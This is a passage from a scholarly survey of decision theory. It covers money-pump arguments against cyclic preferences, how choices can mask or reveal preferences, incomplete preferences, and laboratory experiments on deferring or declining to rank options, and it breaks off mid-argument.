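Backward induction requires a person to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have failed to do so. Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised this difficulty in the late 1980s. To decide about the first persistent offer, Mr. S. must predict what he would do if he refused it. But if accepting is rational by backward induction, he would refuse only by mistake, and after one mistake he might reasonably expect to make another.

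Gustafsson shows how this doubt could stop the persistent-offer pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that he would foolishly turn down the next two offers if he accepted the first, but would accept them if he refused the first. Accepting the first offer then leads to y minus one fee, and refusing it leads to z minus two fees. He prefers z minus two fees, so he should refuse. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, so the only foolish choices he expects are ones that would follow a mistake. His expectations are consistent, and he escapes the pump, having refused to swap x for y even though he prefers y.

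Rabinowicz argued that the objection does not affect the original series of three trades. Mr. S. can reach the third offer only by departing from backward induction, but that offer is the last, so he has no later choices to predict. Rabinowicz added that his remarks about the objection also apply to persistent offers. Dougherty points out that persistent offers are different, because someone who has wrongly refused the first offer still has two choices to make.

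Rabinowicz also suggests that in a short series, someone who starts out firmly convinced of their own rationality could dismiss an earlier mistake as an isolated slip. Dougherty accepts that this may be true of some people but thinks others will be less confident in themselves. Even someone fairly confident might find two slips in a row hard to dismiss, and Mr. S. must also predict what he would do after wrongly refusing twice.

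Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that avoids this problem. In their version, Mr. S. again starts with x, and the department head announces three offers:

1. Mr. S. may pay a fee to keep x.
2. If he declines, he may swap x for z at no charge.
3. If he declines that too, he may swap x for y at no charge.

The series ends as soon as he accepts an offer. At the third offer, he would take y because he prefers it to x. At the second, he would be choosing between z now and y later, and he would take z. At the first, he is choosing between x minus one fee and z, and he pays because he prefers x minus one fee. He has given the department head $25 for a job he already had and passed up two promotions that carried no fee.

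Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a series of choices BI-terminating if every choice that backward induction recommends would end the series. For such a series, they need only assume that Mr. S. stays rational, and keeps trusting his own rationality, as long as he has made no mistakes. Their proof considers whether he could reach the later offers without a mistake.

Suppose he could rationally decline the first two offers. He would still be rational at the third and would take y. But he would have predicted this at the second offer and taken z, which he prefers to y, so he could not rationally have declined both. Now suppose he could rationally decline the first offer. He would still be rational at the second and would take z, since declining again would be a mistake. But he would have predicted this at the first offer, and he prefers x minus one fee to z, so he could not rationally have declined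 the first offer and must accept it.

The proof never relies on what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. No similar proof works for persistent offers, because nothing rules out expectations like those Gustafsson describes, under which accepting the first offer is the mistake. The newer pump can also cost a person much more than one small fee. If a one-cent difference never reversed any of their preferences, a longer series of the same kind would lead them to pay over $1,000,000 at the first offer.

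Gustafsson also considers whether Mr. S. might resist by adopting a policy of self-regulation, which means avoiding any choice that might lead to an outcome he would never have picked from the full list of possible outcomes. He would never have picked x minus a fee from a list that included x, so under this policy he would decline the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof still applies to someone with this policy. If Mr. S. declines, he can expect to end up with z, and he would rather have x minus one fee. But if he did follow the policy and decline, an observer would be wrong to infer that he preferred z to x minus one fee.

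### Dougherty's ice cream

Dougherty avoids the problem differently, with a pump in which a person doesn't need to predict their later choices. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has one pint of each. An ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, offers her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small payment. He then offers her a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and finally a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. He makes all three offers whatever she does.

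Two options at each of three stages make a tree with eight paths. Each row below shows how many pints of each flavour Jones has at the end of one path.

| First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Has she paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Accept | Accept | Refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Accept | Refuse | Accept | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
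| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Whatever Jones later decides about the other two offers, accepting the first gives her one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla and slightly less money. We can check this by comparing each of the first four rows with the row four places below it. She prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus the payment, so accepting is better in every case. Decision theorists say that accepting dominates refusing. The same reasoning applies to the other two offers, so Jones accepts all three and ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money.

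Jones's choices are much easier to interpret than Mr. S.'s. When she trades vanilla for strawberry, she is choosing strawberry over vanilla, because everything else she ends up with is the same whether or not she trades. So the threat of a pump does not always hide a person's preferences. It hid Mr. S.'s preferences because each trade he made changed what he would later trade away.

But an observer can interpret Jones's choices this way only if two assumptions hold. One is that her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she has. Dougherty describes Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when he has one pint but transitive when he has two or more. The pump does not work on Smith, which Dougherty finds unsatisfying because Smith seems just as irrational. It does not work on Mr. S. either, because he cannot hold three jobs and trade them one at a time.

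The other assumption is that accepting one offer does not cause Jones to accept or refuse another. Suppose that she would accept all the later offers if she accepted the first, and refuse them all if she refused it. She would then be choosing between the first row and the last, and she should refuse. Dougherty argues that her decisions are independent enough if her choices do not change her preferences and she always chooses based on her preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that this is not enough, because a choice now could damage her rationality later. She might then refuse an offer just because she preferred to accept it.

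John Cantwell proposed another pump that does not depend on backward induction. Applied to Mr. S., it begins with a choice among three doors. The first door leads to a choice between x for a fee and z for free, the second to a choice between z for a fee and y for free, and the third to a choice between y for a fee and x for free. Whichever door he picks, he pays for a job he could have had for free behind another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not count this as exploitation, since he may end up with a job he prefers to his original one. But his final choice is easy to interpret, because nothing follows it. If he pays for x when he could have had z for free, he prefers x minus a fee to z.

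### A missing preference or a masked one?

Someone might take Schick's reply further and argue that a person who always refuses to trade has no cyclic preferences to criticise. On this view, if Mr. S. never swaps y for z, we have no reason to say that he prefers z.

Taking the refusal to show that Mr. S. lacks cyclic preferences arguably contradicts Schick's explanation of it. Mr. S. turns down z because he predicts that he would then trade it for x. He would make that trade only if he preferred x to z, and he needs to worry about it only because he is otherwise attracted to z. If his preferences did not form a cycle, he would have no pump to avoid. Schick's reply can explain how someone with cyclic preferences keeps their money, but it cannot also show that they never had those preferences. Levy similarly describes the standard objections to the money pump as ways to avoid exploitation without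 resolving the associated irrationality, though whether cyclic preferences are irrational is a separate question.

Even an economist who defines preference as choice should not infer from Mr. S.'s refusal of the second offer that he prefers y to z. He is not choosing between y and z when he refuses, because he could not take z and keep it.

The argument is more convincing when someone refuses in every situation, including when they face no money pump. If they would never pay even a fraction of a cent to swap y for z, we have good reason to doubt that they strictly prefer z.

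A refusal therefore has two possible explanations. A preference is missing if the person does not have it, and masked if they have it but do not act on it because of what they expect to happen next. To find out which is correct, an observer can repeat the offer with a guarantee that no other will follow. Suppose Mr. S. has the associate professorship (y) and has paid one fee. The department head again offers him the full professorship (z) for $25 and promises to make no more offers. Mr. S. can now keep z if he takes it, so he is choosing between y minus one fee and z minus two fees.

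| Person | Second offer, with a third to follow | Same offer, guaranteed to be the last |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. S., whose preferences form a cycle | Refuses | Accepts |
| A colleague who ranks the associate professorship first | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ms. T., who is undecided between title and salary | May do either | May do either |

If Mr. S. accepts with the guarantee, he refused earlier because of the threat, not because he preferred y to z. The colleague refuses both times because he has no preference for z that the threat could hide. Ms. T. is harder to identify because she could make the same choices as Mr. S., refusing the first time and accepting the second, without categorically preferring the full professorship to the associate one.

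The guarantee must apply whether the person accepts or refuses. If the department head promised to stop only after an acceptance, a refusal might lead to more offers, as in the 2020 pump, and Mr. S. would have to take them into account. Mr. S. must also believe the promise, and he may doubt it because the department head takes bribes. If he suspects that the third offer is still coming, he will refuse for the same reason as before.

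A guarantee against exploitation also helps with people who hate being cheated. Gustafsson discusses someone who generally prefers x minus a fee to z, but prefers z when they could have kept x for free. He argues that it is irrational to care about this difference and that we should treat the two versions of x minus a fee as the same outcome. Even if he is right, some people may care about it, and an observer who wants to know how they compare the jobs would need to make sure that nobody is trying to cheat them.

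Testing for a full cycle is harder because it takes three comparisons. The department head breaks his word if he promises Mr. S. that an offer is the last and then returns with another. If he instead announces all three tests beforehand and lets Mr. S. carry each job over to the next, he recreates the money pump. The test is easier with goods that people use up. Someone with cyclic preferences over cups of coffee could choose between two cups each morning and drink the one they picked, leaving nothing to trade the next day.

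## When exploitation is ruled out, what else must hold for a choice to show a categorical preference?

Suppose the department head makes Ms. T. a single offer, to exchange her assistant professorship for the associate one, and guarantees that no other offer will follow. She accepts. This doesn't show that she categorically prefers the associate professorship, because she may have accepted for a reason other than agreement among her permissible rankings. An observer would also have to know that both outcomes are fully described, that she gives no special weight to keeping what she has, that she is free not to choose, and that no secondary criterion decided her choice.

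### Four further conditions

Gustafsson discusses a person who stays at home when the alternative is a trip to Rome, goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home. These choices look cyclic, but the person thinks that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly, and that turning down Rome would not. Once we separate the two ways of staying at home, the choices fit a transitive ranking, with staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and cowardly staying at home last. An observer who recorded both as "home" would report a preference the person doesn't have.

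If we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, we could make any set of choices look consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. People can also treat one outcome as two when it is described differently. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, recall a well-known experiment in which people's choice between two programmes against an epidemic depended on whether the results were described as lives saved or as deaths.

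Someone offered a trade may also keep what she has without preferring it. Suppose Ms. T. keeps whatever job she has unless she categorically prefers the new one. If she has no categorical preference between being an assistant professor and being an associate professor, she would refuse to switch from either job to the other. If each refusal showed a strict preference, she would strictly prefer each job to the other. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain this tendency to stay with what one has. An observer can check for it by changing which job she starts with, or by asking her to choose before she has either. Any burden of switching, such as packing up an office, belongs in the description of the outcome.

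Ms. T. may also have no way to avoid choosing. In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) points out that an undecided person who must take x or y will take one of them, and a person with complete preferences could have taken the same one. He therefore lets people postpone the choice, and counts them as indecisive if and only if they strictly prefer postponing to committing now to either option. Someone who is indifferent about when to choose might postpone too, so he adds a small gain for choosing at once and checks whether they still postpone. Ms. T. would need an option that leaves both jobs open. Declining the swap would not do this, because she would then keep the assistant professorship.

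Finally, a secondary criterion may decide the choice. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, describe someone who judges options by fairness and turns to efficiency only when fairness does not rank them. Option a is fairer than c, but fairness does not rank b against either. Option c is more efficient than b, and b is more efficient than a. This person therefore chooses a over c for fairness, and c over b and b over a for efficiency. If every ranking that respects fairness is permissible, only the choice of a over c shows a categorical preference. An observer who saw only the three choices could not tell which one showed it. Tossing a coin to settle a conflict would hide the lack of a categorical preference in the same way.

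If all these conditions hold, a person whose rankings conflict will leave the choice open, so someone who takes x must have a categorical weak preference for it. But the last condition is very hard to check. To know that no secondary criterion decided the choice, an observer would already have to know whether the person's rankings agreed.

### Mental and behavioural preference

Some economists separate judgement from choice by giving each person two preference relations. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) calls them mental and behavioural preference. Let x ≿ᵐ y mean that the person considers x at least as good as y, and let x ≿ᵇ y mean that the person can choose x when only x and y are available. The strict version x ≻ᵐ y means that the person considers x better than y, and x ≻ᵇ y means that the person always chooses x from the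 pair.

Mental preference is transitive but may be incomplete. Behavioural preference is complete, because a person who faces a pair must take something, but it may not be transitive. For example, suppose a shopper always takes bundle A (4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine) over bundle B (3 cans and 10 bottles), but can't compare either with bundle C (20 cans and 6 bottles). The shopper may then take B over C on one day and C over A on another.

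Three conditions connect the two relations:

- **Consistency.** If the person considers x at least as good as y, they can choose x. In symbols, if x ≿ᵐ y, then x ≿ᵇ y.
- **Possibility.** If the person does not consider x at least as good as y, they can choose y. In symbols, if not x ≿ᵐ y, then y ≿ᵇ x.
- **Strict Consistency.** If the person considers x better than y, they always choose x. In symbols, if x ≻ᵐ y, then x ≻ᵇ y.

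Strict Consistency lets us infer a choice from a strict mental preference, but we can infer little in the other direction. Suppose someone chooses x from the pair {x, y}. They do not always choose y, so y ≻ᵇ x is false. By Strict Consistency, y ≻ᵐ x is also false, which means they do not consider y better. But they may consider x better, consider the two equally good, or be unable to compare them. Consistency allows them to choose x in the first two cases. Possibility allows it in the third, because they do not consider y at least as good as x.

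Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, apply the same reasoning to whole populations. If 60 per cent of people choose x over y, and we set exact indifference aside, the share who strictly prefer x could be anything from zero to 60 per cent, because any of those who chose x may have been unable to compare it with y.

Repeated choices seem to be better evidence, but inferring a strict preference from them depends on Possibility. If someone always chooses x, they cannot choose y. By Possibility they consider x at least as good as y, and by Consistency they do not consider y at least as good as x, so they strictly prefer x. This inference fails for the tenant who goes by the majority of her three rankings. She does not consider flat x at least as good as flat y, because y has the lower rent, but she always takes x. Possibility implies that she could take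 y, which her majority rule never allows. So an observer who assumes Possibility is assuming that no secondary criterion consistently favours one side.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also study a weaker version of the condition, which allows a person to find some probabilities less plausible than others. A less plausible probability justifies choosing an option only if the option does better by a larger margin. Suppose a trader considers every chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. Selling umbrellas earns £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and selling bread earns £4 either way. Bread earns more on average if the chance of rain is below 0.4, and umbrellas earn more if it is above 0.4, so the trader has no mental preference between them.

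Now suppose the extra margin is £10 times the distance of p from 0.5. To justify selling bread, the trader needs a value of p for which £4 is at least £10p plus this margin. For p between 0.2 and 0.5, that sum is £10p + £10(0.5 − p) = £5, and for p above 0.5 it is higher. So the trader always sells umbrellas, despite having no mental preference for selling them.

Strict Consistency is also open to doubt. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues object that a strict mental preference may vanish after a tiny change in the options. Suppose one bet pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another pays nothing in either case. Someone who treats every probability of rain from 0 to 1 as permissible strictly prefers the first bet. If the second bet is changed to lose a penny if it rains and pay a penny if it doesn't, they can no longer compare the two. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore hold that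 a person must always choose x over y only if x has strictly higher expected utility at every permissible probability. This weaker condition permits choices like the earlier bet on ten heads in a row, which ties with the single-toss bet at the two extremes. If we adopt it, choosing x shows only that y is not strictly better at every permissible probability.

### Paying to exchange one option for another

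A person who pays to swap y for x seems to give better evidence of a preference than someone who swaps for free. The money-pump argument already assumes a link between preference and payment, since otherwise someone could escape the pump by never paying. Gustafsson's version of this assumption, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, holds that if someone prefers X to Y, then there is a souring of X that they also prefer to Y. But this lets us infer willingness to pay from preference, and a payment test relies on the converse.

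The tenant's case shows why the second inference can fail. Suppose she has flat y and can pay a fee to swap it for x, and the fee lowers x by 0.1 on every ranking.

| Ranking | Flat y | Flat x minus the fee | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1.9 | x |
| Rent | 2 | −0.1 | y |
| Light | 0 | 0.9 | x |

She pays the fee because x still does better on two of the three rankings. She does not categorically prefer x, with or without the fee, because y does better on rent. A higher fee would not change this. She would pay any fee below 1, and much more if x were much quieter and lighter, but y would still do better on rent.

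The payment shows that she is not indifferent, because if she thought the flats equally good, she would rather keep y than take x and lose the fee. If she chooses only admissible options, at least one permissible ranking must also put x minus the fee as high as y, and therefore x strictly higher than y. If she had taken x for free, that ranking might only have tied x with y.

A refusal to pay can be misleading too. Suppose x and y have the same rent and the same light, but x is quieter. The tenant strictly categorically prefers x, because it is higher on one ranking and level on the others. Yet even a tiny fee puts x below y on rent and light, so under her majority rule she keeps y. She would take x for free but wouldn't pay for it. This doesn't contradict Unidimensional Continuity, which requires only that she would accept x after *some* souring. She would accept a slightly noisier x, since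 it would still be quieter than y and equal in the other respects. But someone who wanted to exploit her preference would have to make x noisier instead of charging her money.

### Sweetening the rejected option

A small bonus can help distinguish indifference from other reasons for a choice. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested this in 1954, and Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned his suggestion into a theorem. Suppose a shopper takes whichever basket has more fruit in total, and the one with more apples if the totals are equal. The shopper takes a basket of two apples and one orange over a basket of one apple and two oranges, but switches if we add a thin slice of orange to the second basket. Danan concludes that if any bonus, however small, reverses the choice, the shopper was indifferent and used the number of apples only to break the tie.

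Danan's proof assumes that the shopper's underlying preferences are complete and continuous, that some slightly better option always exists, and that the shopper always chooses a strictly preferred option. Continuity rules out a shopper who really does care about apples but only when the totals are equal. Completeness rules out incomparability, so a shopper who ignores a small enough bonus must have a strict preference.

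If preferences may be incomplete, a person might ignore the bonus for either of two reasons. The table shows what they might choose from A and B, first without a bonus and then with a very small one.

| Attitude to A and B | A or B | A or sweetened B | Sweetened A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Either | B | A |
| Strictly prefers A | A | A | A |
| Cannot compare them, and picks arbitrarily | Either | Either | Either |
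| Cannot compare them, and follows a rule that favours A | A | A | A |

Someone's choices may reveal that they are picking arbitrarily. Suppose they take A instead of sweetened B, and then B instead of sweetened A, without changing their mind or ever choosing a worse option. If their preferences were complete and transitive, A would be at least as good as sweetened B, which is better than B, which is at least as good as sweetened A, which is better than A. A would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so their preferences must be either incomplete or intransitive.

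The small-bonus test rules out indifference, but it cannot distinguish a strict preference from a fixed rule. If Ms. T. always goes by title when her rankings conflict, she will take the associate professorship over the assistant one, with or without a small bonus on either. A colleague who cares only about title will do the same, so Ms. T.'s choice doesn't show whether she categorically prefers the job.

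The bonus must also be large enough for the person to notice. The coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups may ignore a few extra grains of sugar because they can't taste the difference. The link between sweetening and incomparability is also partly a matter of definition. Gustafsson observes that if we replaced all of a person's indifferences with gaps, and added no further requirements, the person would be no easier to exploit. To make the distinction matter in practice, he stipulates that a gap must survive at least some sourings, and he treats a gap that any souring would break as indifference.

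### Looking at choices from many sets

An observer might learn more from looking at more than one pair. The standard tool for this is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if a person can choose x when y is available, then whenever they can choose y and x is available, they can choose x too. When choices satisfy the axiom, a complete and transitive preference can explain them. Schenone (2023) notes that when choices violate the axiom, either no such preference exists or it does not explain the choices, and the violation alone does not show which.

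In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) replace the axiom with a weaker one and argue that choices can then reveal indecisiveness. They assume that a person is willing to choose any option unless they prefer another available one, and that the observer knows every option the person would be willing to choose. If the person is indifferent between two options, they will be willing to choose both or neither from any set that contains both. If they are indecisive between the two, they may be willing to choose one but not the other from some of those sets.

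Ms. T., for example, is willing to take either an assistant professorship at $6,000 or a full professorship at $4,900. If she is also offered a full professorship at $5,000, she will no longer take the one at $4,900, but she is still willing to be an assistant professor. If she had been indifferent between the original two jobs, the better-paid full professorship would have ruled out both.

This test works only if, for every pair of options that the person can't compare, there is a third option like the better-paid professorship, which is better or worse than one of them and incomparable to the other. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, also points out that if a person is indifferent between some options, we could suppose instead that they can't compare them, and predict exactly the same choices. He proposes a different test for people who choose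 only when one option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise defer. They are indecisive between x and y if and only if they never choose either while the other is available. If we now supposed that a person was indecisive rather than indifferent, our predictions would change, because we would expect them to defer. But Ms. T. wouldn't show her indecision on this test if she used her secondary criterion instead of deferring.

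For any options a and b, Manzini and Mariotti add a third, a ⊕ b, which keeps both open. If preference means choice, they argue, a person is unable to compare a and b if and only if they choose a ⊕ b over each. They accept that this fails if preference means judgement. In their example, Mr. Q is taking Miss She to the cinema and then to dinner, and can't decide whether a cheap bar would seem stingy or an expensive restaurant would seem excessive. One cinema is next to a bar, another is next to a restaurant, and a third is next to both. He might avoid the third because an unsettled decision would spoil the film, so he chooses without postponing even though he is still undecided about which is better. Someone who expects to know no more tomorrow than today also has little reason to postpone.

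Manzini and Mariotti also propose a principle that excludes cycles without mentioning exploitation. If you prefer a to b and c to d, you should prefer keeping a and c open (a ⊕ c) to keeping b and d open (b ⊕ d). Suppose Mr. S. prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The first two preferences imply that he prefers a ⊕ b to b ⊕ c. With the third, the principle implies that he prefers a ⊕ b ⊕ c to b ⊕ c ⊕ a, which is the same option. Manzini and Mariotti call the principle uncontroversial because whatever someone would choose in the worse situation, they could choose something they prefer in the better one. Mr. S. could reply that this is also true when he compares the choice among all three jobs with itself, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another of the three. Unlike someone with acyclic preferences, he therefore has a reason to reject the principle.

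Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to recover mental preferences from pairwise choices alone, under the assumptions of their theory and provided that the outcomes do not include both a best and a worst one. A person considers x at least as good as y if and only if, for every option z, they can choose z over y whenever they can choose z over x, and can choose x over z whenever they can choose y over z. For example, the shopper's first bundle has 4 cans and 11 bottles, and the second has 20 cans and 6 bottles. The shopper might choose 19 cans and 5 bottles over the first bundle but never over the second, so they do not consider the first at least as good as the second. They might also choose 3 cans and 10 bottles over the second bundle but never over the first, so they do not consider the second at least as good as the first.

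The same method works for the tenant, although their theory doesn't cover her majority rule. She chooses z over x but not over y, so x is not at least as good as y, even though she always chooses x over y. With enough flats to compare, the method recovers exactly the comparisons on which all her rankings agree. If y is above x on one ranking, we can describe a flat that falls between them on that ranking, above both on another, and below both on the third. She would choose that flat over x but not over y.

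This method gives much better evidence than a single choice, but it assumes that mental preference is transitive. Mr. S. chooses the assistant professorship over the full one but not over the associate one. The method therefore implies that he does not consider the full professorship at least as good as the associate one, though he insists that he does. It cannot show whether he has cyclic preferences or no preferences among the jobs, because it rules out cyclic preferences from the start.

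Beresteanu and Rigotti instead look for something that changes people's choices without affecting their preferences, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. If the order changes how many people vote for a candidate, and exact indifference is rare enough to ignore, some voters must have incomplete preferences, meaning they can't rank the candidates. This method doesn't identify which voters those are.

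### Is preference anything more than choice?

An economist who defines preference by choice might object that this effort is unnecessary. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes it, the revealed preference theory of Paul Samuelson and John Hicks is not meant to measure an inner sensation, and it rules out incomparability by assuming complete preferences.

This objection looks quite strong in the tenant's case. She takes x over y every time, pays to do so, and can explain why. Her majority rule predicts all her pairwise choices, so an observer who knows the rule gains nothing from also knowing that she has no categorical preference. We could say that she prefers x, and that "categorical preference" is just a name for cases in which all her rankings agree.

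One can hold this view without reducing preference to behaviour. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred, who can buy a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. For each pair, Baumann adds the advantage in taste to the advantage in price, counting a disadvantage as negative.

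| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Baumann considers them genuine and sees nothing irrational in them, because Fred weighs both considerations in every comparison. If Fred prefers pizza to saltimbocca although it tastes worse, it seems arbitrary to deny that the tenant prefers x to y because it costs more to rent.

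A defender of Levi can accept Baumann's description of Fred and still distinguish him from the tenant. Fred has decided how much taste and price matter in each comparison, so he has no conflict left to resolve. The tenant hasn't decided how much quiet, rent and light matter, and uses a majority rule because she needs somewhere to live. If she later decides that rent matters most, she will be making up her mind for the first time, whereas Fred would be changing his if he decided that only price matters. Until she decides, she has a reason to pay for more time to think, which Fred lacks. If she had adopted the majority rule as her final view of how flats compare, she would be like Fred, and her choices would express her preferences.

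Some people may resemble Fred in some choices and the tenant in others. Nishimura and Ok (2018) developed a theory of choice for preferences that are both incomplete and nontransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both features in its data and notes that nobody has yet put such a model into the standard form for choice under uncertainty or tested it.

The distinction also matters to anyone who uses choices to judge whether a person is better off. Danan gives the example of a planner choosing between two policies. One citizen strictly prefers the first policy, and another is indifferent but happens to pick the second. If the planner treats both choices as strict preferences, the citizens seem to disagree, and the planner misses that the first policy is better for one of them and worse for neither.

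A housing officer could make a similar mistake by counting each flat the tenant chooses as an improvement. A full round of paid swaps would then count as three improvements, although it leaves her worse off on every ranking. Cailloux and Destercke accept that defining preference by choice may suit some research in experimental psychology, but doubt that it suits advice or recommendations. Someone who only wants to predict which flat the tenant will take can use her majority rule and ignore the rankings behind it, but the housing officer needs to know that moving to x would leave her worse off on rent.

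## Can experiments tell a preference from a forced choice?

Most laboratory studies of choice make people take one of the options whether or not they have made up their minds, as Ms. T. had to when only two jobs were left. Some economists instead let people put off the choice, say they don't know, or leave the decision to chance.

### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022) asked whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. They ran two experiments with five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. The only wireless one, for example, came from a lesser-known brand. Each subject saw all 26 sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every set, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now" instead.

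At the end, the experimenters picked one set at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that set paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and switched to another paid £4 or £6. So in the first experiment, subjects who thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of switching could expect to save money by deferring.

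The analysis covered 128 subjects who had to choose and 154 who could defer. Of those who could defer, 54 did so at least once, and these subjects deferred at nearly half of the sets. The table compares the choices that the two groups actually made. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Measure | Had to choose | Could defer | p-value |
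|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects who never violated the weak axiom of revealed preference | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Average number of choices to remove before the rest fit one ranking | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Average number of better headsets passed over, on the ranking that fits best | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.035 |

These differences are statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined. People who skip difficult sets also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same sets as the real subjects. Almost none of the simulated choosers who faced all 26 sets were consistent, but about 10 per cent of those who skipped some sets were. Subtracting these percentages from those of the real subjects shrinks the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4.

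The effect was much clearer among subjects who scored as more indecisive on a questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 47 per cent were consistent when they had to choose and 78 per cent when they could defer. In the least indecisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. We would expect this if being forced to choose makes undecided people contradict themselves.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also compared two models of how people choose. In the first, a person has a complete ranking and always takes the best headset. In the second, the ranking may have gaps, and the person chooses a headset only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defers. The complete ranking was the better fit for everyone who had to choose, and a perfect fit for 57 per cent of them. It was also the better fit for 71 per cent of those who could defer. But among the 54 people who did defer,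 the model with gaps was the better fit for 81 per cent, and a perfect fit for 30 per cent.

The design partly guarantees this result. A complete ranking mispredicts every deferral, and a ranking with gaps always mispredicts at least one choice by a person who is unable to defer. The perfect fits are better evidence, but eight subjects deferred at all or nearly all of the sets, and a ranking that compares no two headsets would fit them well because it predicts deferral every time.

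In a third experiment, with pairs of lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no overall difference in consistency between the groups. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people may defer because their preferences are changing, because they like to keep their options open, or because they want time to learn. Some subjects in the first headset experiment may have deferred to get more information, since they could try the headsets before their final choice, but subjects in the second experiment deferred about as often without that opportunity.

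### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online subjects directly whether they could compare two gambles. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

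To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and pick a gamble for them from a new pair. The algorithm ignored any pair that a subject said they didn't know how to rank, but a guess could lead it to pick a worse gamble for them.

About 39 per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but they said it for only 2 to 3 per cent of the pairs. They seem to have understood the difference between not knowing and being indifferent. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and to say they didn't know when the gambles were very different.

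Some subjects might have been unsure how likely a verb was, and others how much risk to accept for a larger prize. To find out which mattered more, Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with new subjects and told them the probability. The share who said "I don't know" at least once was 37 per cent, almost the same as before. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from undecided values, as with Ms. T., rather than undecided probabilities.

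The same subjects also compared every pair without the options of indifference and "I don't know". They reversed their ranking in 14 per cent of the comparisons where they had reported a strict preference, and 95 per cent of subjects did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people had gaps in their preferences that they were not aware of. As evidence, they point out that reversals were most common for the pairs that other subjects most often said they couldn't rank. But people with complete preferences might also make more mistakes about difficult pairs, so the reversals could be noise.

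Intransitive choices were far more common when subjects had to choose. Indifference and "I don't know" answers explain about a third of them. The rest need another explanation, such as mistakes or gaps in preference that subjects didn't notice.

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers. For example, a subject who would most like to toss a coin between two gambles cannot convey this preference to the algorithm.

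### A test that complete preferences can fail

Halevy and colleagues designed a test that does not rely on people reporting their own indecision. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes, such as two squares or two rectangles, and asked them to bet on which was larger. Students could choose either bet or any random mixture of the two. For each bet, they also stated, as a single number or a range, what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet.

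To decide what the student received, the computer drew a lottery at random and compared its chance of winning with the range. If the chance was above the range, the student got the lottery, and if it was below, the student got the bet. If it was within the range, a coin toss decided between them.

Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. If the student's preferences are complete, we can reason as follows.

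1. At 55 per cent, the student accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery when they could have had the lottery for certain. So they find the coin toss at least as good as the lottery.
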